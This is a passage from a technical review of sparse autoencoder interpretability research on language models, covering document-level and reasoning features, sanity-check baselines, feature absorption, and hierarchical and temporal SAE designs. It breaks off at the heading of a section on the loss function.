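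On prompts asking for a fictional story, however, the score fell from 0.719 to 0.110, even though the top feature's description, a request for creative writing, was a reasonable match. A good description therefore doesn't guarantee a useful feature. For brief responses, the score fell from 0.657 to 0.434, and the top feature was for instructions to be brief rather than for brevity itself.

### What maximum pooling keeps and loses

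Maximum pooling largely solves the problem of scattered firing, but it can only combine values the SAE has produced. If the dictionary has no feature for a dry textbook tone, the pooled vector won't have one either, although several features for formal words may together suggest the tone.

The maximum also doesn't record how many tokens a feature was active on. A cookery lesson that mentions inheritance once could get the same value for genetics as a whole genetics exam. Occasional errors become a serious problem in long documents, particularly when each feature is recorded only as present or absent. If a feature fired wrongly on one token in 1,000, independently, it would fire wrongly at least once in 39% of 500-token documents and 86% of 2,000-token documents.

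Summarizing a document by each feature's maximum activation favors rare, distinctive tokens. Suppose a feature for "snapdragon" fires once with a strength of 8, while a feature for formal tone has a strength of 1 on all 200 tokens. The maximum gives them values of 8 and 1, while a sum would give them 8 and 200. But summing would also give large values to features for commas and other common tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compares both kinds of pooling to features trained on whole conversation turns.

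A pooled feature can predict a property of documents without representing that property. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which one feature distinguished human-written from AI-generated text but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Such a feature might be useful on that dataset but fail on another.

### Features that stay active

Some per-token features fire over long stretches without any pooling. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. The features they examined included ones for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A feature for Arabic script can stay active through an Arabic text just because nearly every token contains that script. The DNA and base64 features are somewhat better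 evidence of context, because short strings of letters from DNA or base64 can also appear in ordinary text.

Other features are active on a large share of tokens. In the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, the densest feature fired on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in the text. Another, active on about 20%, seemed to track repetition, although a random sample of its activations mostly looked unrelated.

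In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked whether dense features, which they defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, are an accident of training. They mostly studied Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the directions of the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned few dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features didn't have this effect, so the dense features seem to reflect something in the model's activations.

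Many token features have little to do with topic or style. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, and others relate to parts of speech or to how uncertain the model is about the next token. But Sun and colleagues found features in the middle layers that stay active over long stretches and appear to follow the current subject. These come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and which feature in a pair is active often changes when the subject does. One pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

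To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues steered it towards each feature in a pair. A language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to passages from the same text where the first feature had fired or to those where the second had. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the intended subject. For the pairs that did best, the judge rated only 2% to 5% of cases unclear, compared with 53% to 80% when the example passages came from other texts.

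Sun and colleagues suggest that these features mark whichever idea is current, so their meaning depends on the text, but they can't rule out that the features have a fixed, very abstract meaning. The rise in unclear cases doesn't show which explanation is right, because any continuation is likely to resemble the text it came from more than an unrelated text. The change of direction under steering is stronger evidence that the features track context.

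If the suggestion is right, researchers have missed some document-level features because no single description fits them. A researcher who compares examples from many documents would see no connection between casinos, healthcare and press conferences. Maximum pooling wouldn't help much, because a feature that fires on a fifth of all tokens will probably fire somewhere in almost every long document.

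### Dictionaries trained on text embeddings

Another way to get document-level features is to train the SAE on text embeddings instead of token activations. The 2024 workshop paper *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reported that this produced features with higher interpretability scores than those of SAEs trained on language model activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* later used such features to propose hypotheses about what predicts an outcome, such as which headlines people click on.

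The SAE has an easier task here because the embedding already summarises the text and has probably lost much of the detail about individual tokens. But the features describe what the embedding model kept from the text, which may differ from what a language model represents while processing or generating text.

Jiang and colleagues measured part of this difference by training classifiers to predict, from a response's text embedding, which token features had fired in it. Compared with other features of similar frequency, those for renewable energy and musical artists were among the easiest to predict. Those for command-line arguments and attempts to do something were among the hardest, although their descriptions were no less accurate.

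## Testing whether reasoning features respond to reasoning or to words

Language models that write out their reasoning often use words such as "wait", "but" and "let". A feature that fires only on those words will still separate reasoning from other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by George Ma, Zhongyuan Liang, Irene Chen and Somayeh Sojoudi, tests whether this explains the "reasoning features" that researchers have found with SAEs. Reasoning is a useful test case for document-level context because it can run over many sentences, and a writer can express the same steps in very different words.

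### How contrast selects features

Researchers usually look for reasoning features by comparing texts with and without reasoning. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein extracted features from two small models while the models solved school mathematics problems, once with a prompt to write out the steps and once without. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) instead looked for features active around words that people use when they reason.

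Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning collections. One, s1K, has hard mathematics problems with detailed solutions, and the other, General Inquiry, has questions from many fields with the reasoning written out. For comparison they took 1,000 texts from the Pile, and they cut all the texts to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's largest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's $d$:

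$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{other}}}{s_i},$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average of those largest activations and $s_i$ their standard deviation, pooled over the two groups. A value of 1 means that the feature's average is one standard deviation higher on reasoning text. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates.

This comparison picks up any difference between the collections, including subject matter and the use of "I". If the candidates represented reasoning in general, the two reasoning collections should have produced similar lists. In the Gemma 3 models, the lists shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 features. Some of the features that weren't shared might represent particular kinds of reasoning, but they can't all represent reasoning in general.

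This comparison doesn't account for how long a feature stays active, and neither does the maximum pooling that Jiang and colleagues used. Duration would help distinguish a document-level feature from one that responds to a cue word.

### Putting the words into other texts

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They then inserted a few of these into 64-token passages from the Pile in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or adding a three-token phrase. They classified the feature by the method that raised its activation most. An increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations counted as a weak effect, and at least 0.8 as a large effect.

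| Model | Layers | Candidates with at least a weak effect | Candidates with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17, 22, 27 | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17, 22, 27 | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 43–56% | 1–2% |

The paper's main result, that 45% to 90% of candidates activate after a few tokens are inserted, covers the first three models and includes weak effects. Large effects were much less common, and were rare in the Gemma 2 models. "Activate" also overstates the change. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, with candidates from s1K, the average activation was already 417 before the insertion and rose to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few very active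 features probably account for much of the apparent match.

Choosing the best of eight methods should not matter much, because with 500 passages on each side chance would rarely produce an effect of 0.2. A bigger concern is that the comparison was with untouched passages, since inserting three arbitrary words might also disturb some features. A control with random words would show by how much.

In the same configuration, putting the tokens at the start of the text worked best for about 70% of the candidates, but this method also gives the weakest evidence against a reasoning feature. An activation can't depend on later text, so when the model has processed only "Wait", its activations can't reflect the ordinary web page that follows. A reasoning feature could sensibly fire there if the model predicts that reasoning will come next. Inserting the same words in the middle of a recipe is a fairer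 test, because the activations can then reflect the recipe text that came before.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Some candidate features hardly responded to inserted words. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of these per configuration using a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. Given the tokens and examples that activated a feature most strongly, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of text. The first contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature, and it succeeded if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original examples. The second paraphrased a strongly activating example while keeping its meaning, and it succeeded if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The process ran for up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind, and stopped early after three successes of each.

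None of the 248 features examined in the first three models qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini gave 236 of the rejections a high confidence rating. Another 117 features from the other three models failed to qualify.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired strongly on explanations built from phrases such as "I needed to" and "Initially, I need to", but it also fired on directions for tourists, who "first need to traverse the dense jungle path". Another fired on a text that worked out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. It barely fired on a paraphrase that gave the same subtraction without "I need to" or "Initially", but it did fire on an account of someone methodically stocking a break room. These features depend much more on the style of a step-by-step account than on whether anyone is solving a problem.

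The test is very strict, though. A feature that was right on 95% of natural texts would still fail if Gemini found three errors of each kind in 50 attempts. It would help to run the same search on a dense probe trained to recognise reasoning, because if the probe also failed, we would learn little from the test about SAEs in particular.

Some of the judgements are also debatable. One text judged free of reasoning explains how to pack china by wrapping the plates separately and cushioning the cups one by one. That is a plan, and a feature for planning would be high-level by most standards. Some paraphrases also changed more than the wording. One original passage shows how to multiply 63 by 400, first by 4 and then by 100, while what seems to be its paraphrase only recommends using powers of ten. A reasoning feature should become less active when a paraphrase drops the steps.

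Even with these objections, the paraphrases are stronger evidence than the inserted words. A feature that responds to "I need to" could also respond to reasoning that is worded differently, but near-zero activation on the sticker paraphrase is incompatible with that.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. A feature might respond partly to words and partly to reasoning, or reasoning might be spread over many features. They did not search the rest of the dictionary, so they could have missed a reasoning feature with a lower $d$. They also tested only per-token SAEs. Other researchers have looked for backtracking with dictionaries that encode several tokens together, and have used SAEs trained on whole spans of text to look for it in passages without cue words.

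### What steering adds

The paper also includes a small steering experiment on Gemma 3 12B. Ma and colleagues took the top three s1K candidates at layer 22 and added each one's direction to the activations at twice its maximum strength. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Steering | Accuracy on AIME | Accuracy on GPQA |
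|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Towards feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Towards feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Towards feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the abstract describes these as "minimal changes". GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the intervention may have stopped the model from producing usable answers. The experiment used only one steering strength, so it can't show whether weaker steering would have helped.

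Other studies have reported gains. Galichin and colleagues found that amplifying their features improved benchmark performance by 2.2% and made reasoning traces 20.5% longer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selected features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranked them by how well they controlled the model. It reports a gain of 7 percentage points in accuracy.

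Neither gain shows that a feature represents reasoning. If steering makes a model write "wait" more often, the model may then check its work because checking usually follows "wait" in its training data. The feature could detect only the word and still be a good way to trigger reasoning.

### Why a sparse code might keep the cue and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

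$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is a cue direction that all reasoning texts share, such as one for "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ represents what differs between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and choice of steps. It varies randomly along $k-1$ directions orthogonal to each other and to $v_1$, and its expected squared length is 1. The dictionary contains exactly these $k$ directions, so only sparsity can cause any loss.

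An L1 penalty moves every strength towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any that are smaller than that. The cue therefore keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$. The varying part may be just as large in total, but its typical strength along any one direction is only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. Theorem 3.1 limits how much of it survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k}\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

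Suppose $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The cue survives at a strength of 0.75, so it keeps 56% of its original squared size. For the varying part, the exact formula behind the theorem gives a surviving share of 42% if that part is spread over 4 directions, and only about 0.2% if it is spread over 100.

The reasoning is spread over many directions, so it has no single feature that could compete for a slot. This differs from the mechanism described earlier, in which a topic feature lost its slot because it was weaker than the token-specific features.

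The effect is weaker for TopK, which keeps the largest strengths whatever their size. Ma and colleagues prove that TopK preserves a share of the varying part that is at most on the order of $K\log k/k$, where $K$ is the number of active features and $k$ is the number of directions. This bound is small only when $k$ is much larger than $K$. Keeping the 20 largest of 200 directions would preserve about 44% of the varying part, and keeping 20 of 2,000 about 8%.

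The main limit on the argument is that $v_1$ is whatever all the reasoning texts have in common, which need not be a word. If a language model had a direction for "now working through a problem" that was active in every reasoning text, that direction would be $v_1$, and a sparse code would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem shows that sparse codes favour what is constant over what varies in many ways. The theoretical model rests on the assumption that reasoning has no constant direction of its own, which has to be tested empirically. The same assumption is less plausible for topic, since genetics texts could easily share a direction for genetics.

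### Scores that partly untrained autoencoders can match

The tests on reasoning features suggest that a feature can look convincing for the wrong reason. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly how well an SAE can do on the usual scores if part of it never learns anything. Several of them had worked on the earlier search for reasoning features.

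The SAEs had about 74,000 features, with an average of 160 active per token, and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one variant, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, called soft-frozen, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third, the encoder's directions stayed random, so training could adjust each feature's firing threshold but not the direction it responded to.

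The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs. The probes classify texts by properties such as sentiment, language and news topic. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe with one feature | Probe with five features | Causal editing |
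|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In automated interpretation, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 to 0.88, almost as well as the fully trained one at 0.90. No single baseline matches trained SAEs on all the usual measures, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines do. The soft-frozen SAE is best at causal editing but falls well behind on the probe with five features. The SAE with a random decoder does better on probes but poorly on editing. Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the probe with one feature and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

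The soft-frozen SAE is also only partly random. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, a direction can still have a learned component 0.6 times its total length, and the encoder is trained as usual. Probes and automated interpretation depend on when features fire, which the encoder determines, so the SAE with a random encoder is a better baseline for them. The random-encoder SAE did noticeably worse, and only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

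Still, on its probe with one feature, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.22 above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and the SAE with a random encoder scored 0.14 above it. The random encoder thus achieved over 60% of the gain without learning what any feature should detect. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of the tens of thousands of features will match a given property by chance. A topic probe that reaches 0.70 therefore doesn't show that training has produced a topic feature.

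A high interpretability score also doesn't establish whether a feature responds to reasoning or to words. The test used 50 excerpts on which a feature fired and 50 random ones on which it didn't. For a feature that fires on "wait", the descriptions "the word wait" and "reconsidering an argument" might both score well, because few random excerpts would fit either. To distinguish them, the test would need excerpts that use "wait" in another sense, such as waiting for a bus, and excerpts in which a writer reconsiders an argument without using the word.

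An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.

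Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They suggest comparing any new architecture with frozen versions of itself. They haven't done this for crosscoders, which encode several sets of activations together, and they don't claim that the gaps they measured would be the same there.

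## Dictionaries arranged from general to specific features

General features often get worse as a dictionary grows, even though a larger dictionary has room for more features of every kind, including document-level ones. Where a small dictionary has one feature for mathematics, a larger one may have separate features for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting, and it need not do much harm. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants all the words starting with L can use both.

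Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still appears to have the same meaning and fails to fire only where a more specific feature fires instead. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had their own features.

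### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose the activations contain two orthogonal unit vectors, $f_1$ for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for the word "short". The activation on "short" is then $f_1 + f_2$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both features active on "short". If the second feature had the direction $f_1 + f_2$ instead, the first could stay at zero on that word, and the reconstruction would still be perfect with one active feature instead of two.

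Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty favours this solution. They let a number $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The first feature responds to $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and writes $f_1$, while the second responds to $f_2$ and writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On "short", their strengths are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

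for every value of $\delta$. If a share $p$ of the activations contains both directions and a share $q$ contains only $f_1$, the average penalty is proportional to $p(2-\delta) + q$. It falls steadily as absorption increases, and the squared error stays at zero throughout.

The proof allows the second feature's direction to be longer than one, which many SAEs don't permit. With a length of one, the combined feature would need a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 for separate features. Under TopK the gain is simpler, because full absorption frees a slot for another feature.

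A sparsity penalty can also work the other way. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a case in which a shared direction for fruit replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose that $k$ of the specific features apply at once, that each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, and that every active feature costs $\lambda$. Using the specific features costs $\lambda k$. Using the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

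$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

If only one specific feature applies, using the shared direction never lowers the sparsity penalty. This is probably usual for a single token, whereas a passage about fruit would involve many specific features at once.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption with first letters because the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and took the activation at "dog". They trained a linear probe on these activations as the standard and, for each letter, compared it with the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. None of the SAEs matched the probe, although the activations contained the information.

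The example of "short" comes from an SAE at layer 3. Its feature for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81, which combines the share of its firings that were correct with the share of S words it fired on. It fired on most S words but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe as the S feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

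Chanin and colleagues tested which feature mattered to the model by setting features to zero and measuring how much less the model favoured the correct letter. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature, zeroing it had little effect. The feature for "short" was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the general "starts with S" feature should have supplied for that word.

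They then calculated an absorption rate, which is the share of the words the probe classifies correctly that meet two conditions. The letter's own features all stay at zero, and a single other feature, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher for larger dictionaries and for those with fewer active features. It probably understates absorption, because it misses words on which several features share the absorbed direction or the letter's own features still fire weakly.

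### Holes in a topic feature

The word "short" always starts with S, but "cell" can refer to part of a prison, spreadsheet or battery as well as to genetics. In an artificial test, Chanin and colleagues made a specific feature occur with a general one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. When both were present, the general feature's strength fell from 1.00 to 0.67 rather than to zero. "Cell" surely occurs outside genetics more than 5% of the time, so a feature for the word alone would absorb little of the topic.

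A large dictionary can avoid this difficulty by learning a feature for the word "cell" in genetics text. This feature need not fire outside genetics, so it is a strict special case of the topic, just as "short" is a strict special case of words starting with S. Its direction would combine the word and the topic, and it would use one slot instead of the two that separate features use. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition and give the example of a single "red triangle" feature replacing separate features for "red" and "triangle".

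If the dictionary did the same for "inheritance", "dominance" and "crosses", the genetics feature would stay at zero on the words most typical of genetics. Covering 50 typical words for each of 200 topics would take 10,000 features. That is too many for a dictionary of 4,096 features but would fit in one of 65,536, so topic features in a larger dictionary could stay at zero on more of their typical words.

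These holes have a different cause from the gaps in the slot example, where the reconstruction lost the topic because its contribution was too small. With composition, the reconstruction still contains the topic, but in features that a researcher would label as words. A dense probe on the features could recover the topic, while a probe on a single feature would miss it wherever the combined features had replaced that feature.

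*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example of this, using a token from a sentence about the creator of the Smurfs comics. In an ordinary SAE with about 16,000 features, the token activated features for words ending in "ey", words with "Pe" and parts of artists' names. None of the 32 strongest features represented the comic-book context. We can't tell from one token whether a comic-book feature was absorbed, too weak to rank among those 32, or missing from the dictionary.

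### The Matryoshka SAE

Absorption works because a specific feature can fill in for the general one. Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, to take away that help. It puts its features in a fixed order and requires the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation alone. Their main version had 65,536 features and five nested sizes, $\mathcal{M} = \{2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536\}$. The loss is the sum of the five errors:

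$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x_t - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_{t,i}\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

plus a term that keeps features from falling out of use. The encoder runs only once, and one BatchTopK budget covers the whole dictionary.

Suppose the S feature is in the first group and the "short" feature in the last. If both fire on "short", the four smaller reconstructions each lack only $f_2$ and have an error of 1, for a total of 4. If the "short" feature absorbs the S feature, the four smaller reconstructions contain nothing and each have an error of 2, for a total of 8. Absorption still saves a slot, but it now adds 4 units of error.

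The same arithmetic helps a topic feature compete with rare words. In the earlier example, the topic reduced the error on a token by 0.5 units and the word "pink" reduced it by 2. If the topic is in the first group, its reduction counts in all five errors, for a total of 2.5, while the reduction from "pink" in the last group counts once. The loss would then favour the topic, but BatchTopK still keeps the strongest features, so the encoder would have to learn to activate "pink" less strongly. A feature for commas could also be in the first group, where its reduction of 2 would count five times, so nested training does not give topics an advantage over common punctuation.

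Most active features come from the early part of the dictionary. In a smaller Matryoshka SAE with an average of 32 active features, 22 were among the first 2,304 of its 36,864 features.

Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and measured absorption with the first-letter test. The table compares dictionaries with an average of 40 active features.

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
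|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

A tenfold fall in absorption seems worth the loss of two points of explained variance. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger groups more weight in the loss function, the SAE's output preserved the model's predictions about as well as a BatchTopK SAE's, but absorption got worse. Training with five groups took about 50% longer. Their test on models trained to play chess and Othello, where the true features are known, showed no clear advantage over other SAEs.

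First letters are a property of single tokens, though, so the fall in absorption doesn't show how often a topic feature still fails to fire on text about its topic. The probing results are more relevant to document-level context. Bussmann and colleagues used 35 yes-no tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news, and trained each probe on the single most relevant feature. The Matryoshka SAE did better than BatchTopK at every level of sparsity they tried. But they averaged each feature over all the tokens of a text before training the probe, so a feature for sports news could do well while firing on only a few words. Later work on neighbouring tokens has used the Matryoshka SAE as a baseline for semantic probing, and researchers have also trained a nested SAE on whole conversation turns.

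Nested training introduces its own distortion. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied dictionaries with too few features for everything in the data in *Feature Hedging*. If two properties tend to occur together and only one has a feature, training mixes some of the other property into that feature because this lowers the squared error. In one artificial test, a specific property was present in a fifth of the cases where a general one was. An SAE with a single feature learned mostly the general direction, with the specific one mixed in at about a quarter of its weight.

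The first group of features in a Matryoshka SAE is a small dictionary of this kind. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the mixing was much more severe with 4,096 features or fewer, and the first group in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE had 2,048 features. A genetics feature in that group might therefore contain some of the direction for a dry textbook tone, and steering with it would then change both the subject and the tone. Adjusting the weights of the groups gave a better balance between absorption and mixing, but removed neither.

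Some absorption also remains in a milder form. In tests on image data, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that general features that stay active in a Matryoshka SAE still tend to weaken as the specific feature gets stronger. A topic feature with this fault would weaken on words typical of the topic instead of turning off.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

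Muchane and colleagues make the hierarchy explicit. Their SAE has an ordinary top level, and each top-level feature $j$ has a small SAE of its own, which works in a space of only four or eight dimensions:

$$\hat{x}_t = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Big( z_{t,j}\, d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x_t) \Big).$$

The matrix $V_j$ maps the activation into the small space and $U_j$ maps the result back. Each small SAE runs only if its parent feature is active, and it contributes one low-level feature. In one example, the parent represents marriage and the features below it represent divorce, engagement and marriage itself. A low-level feature can't completely absorb its parent, because it can't fire unless the parent is active, but another top-level feature still could.

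A hierarchical SAE trained on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages, reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE with as many features as the hierarchical SAE has at its top level. It also had less feature absorption on first letters. The better reconstruction is partly to be expected, because the hierarchical SAE can have 64 active features, 32 at the top level and one below each, instead of 32.

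A translation test is more relevant to meaning. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token in each language. For the hierarchical SAE, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 features differed between English and French, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. In the Smurfs example, the hierarchical SAE also had an active feature for comic books.

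Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder computes all the features at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older method that picks one feature at a time. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder $r$, finds the feature $d_j$ that best matches it, and subtracts that feature's contribution:

$$r \leftarrow r - (d_j^\top r)\, d_j .$$

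It then repeats the search on what is left. Removing a strong general direction may make a specific one that overlapped with it easier to find.

Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on artificial data with 11 general concepts, three of which had three specific concepts each. Ordinary SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. Matching pursuit recovered both when the overlap between concepts was low or moderate, but not when it was high. Most of the other experiments used vision models, where matching pursuit explained more variance with the same number of features. Costa and colleagues present it as a tool for studying hierarchical concepts, not as a generally superior SAE.

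The method selects weak topic features only after stronger token-specific ones, because each step picks the feature that most reduces the squared error, by $(d_j^\top r)^2$. A combined feature for "cell" in genetics text would also match better than a separate feature for either the word or the topic. However, a researcher can run more steps after training without making the reconstruction worse, which might bring out weaker features.

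### General and lasting features

A feature can apply to many kinds of text but be active only briefly in each, or apply to very few texts and stay active throughout them.

| | Active on a token or two | Active through a whole text |
|---|---|---|
| General | a plural noun | English prose |
| Specific | the word "snapdragon" | a letter written by Darwin |

Nested training mainly gives early places in the dictionary to features that reduce the error often. Suppose a plural-noun feature is active on 5% of all tokens and reduces the error by 2 units each time, an average of 0.1 per token. A feature for Darwin's letters might reduce it by 0.5 units on every token of one document in 10,000, an average of 0.00005. The plural-noun feature is then 2,000 times more useful to the first group, although only the Darwin feature describes a document. A feature for English prose could be placed early because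 it is common and stays active throughout a document.

The hierarchies that Muchane and colleagues show are also mostly about the current word. Divorce is a more specific idea than marriage, but a feature for either may be active for only one token.

Confusing the two properties can also produce false hierarchies. Researchers often call one feature the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found in *Tree SAE* that this rule made a feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", and made a feature with no clear meaning that fired on 20% of tokens the parent of many others. A feature that stayed active through all of Darwin's letters could also look like the parent of a feature for a plant he often wrote about, although the plant is not a kind of letter.

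Cao and colleagues add a second condition, that the parent's direction must help reconstruct the child's concept. They estimate that concept's direction with a probe trained to detect when the child fires. This condition rejects the political feature, but it might not reject the plant feature, because the activations on the plant's name could also contain the direction for Darwin's letters.

Making a feature more general therefore doesn't make it stay active for longer, and all these SAEs encode each token separately. Muchane and colleagues also shuffled the activations before training, so their SAE could not have learned which words were next to each other.

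## Training neighbouring tokens to share features

The contrastive temporal SAE (T-SAE) trains on pairs of neighbouring activations, so its loss can favour features that stay active from one token to the next. Bhalla and colleagues added one loss term to a Matryoshka SAE with two groups of features. This term rewards similar activations in the first group on neighbouring tokens. The abstract of *Priors in Time* also uses the name "Temporal SAE" for its own method, which instead predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens.

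### Meaning as the slow part of a text

Bhalla and colleagues imagine a speaker who chooses each word based on the words so far, high-level variables $h_t$, and low-level variables $l_t$. They borrow the idea from work in linguistics that treats topics as long-range and syntax as mostly short-range.

They then make two assumptions about how a language model stores these variables. The first is that $h_t$ is nearly the same at any two positions in a text. The second is that the activation is a sum of a high-level and a low-level part, and that the high-level part alone comes within a distance $\epsilon$ of it:

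$$x_t = g_H(h_t) + g_L(l_t), \qquad \lVert x_t - g_H(h_t) \rVert_2 \le \epsilon .$$

The two assumptions conflict. If $h_t$ is the same at two positions, $g_H(h_t)$ is the same vector at both, and two activations that are each within $\epsilon$ of it can be at most $2\epsilon$ apart. The activations for "pink" and for a comma in the snapdragon question probably differ a lot, so $\epsilon$ must be large, and the high-level part can be little more than a rough average for the passage. Training involves the same conflict, because the high-level features have to reconstruct each token's activation and also stay close to those of the previous token.

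### The loss

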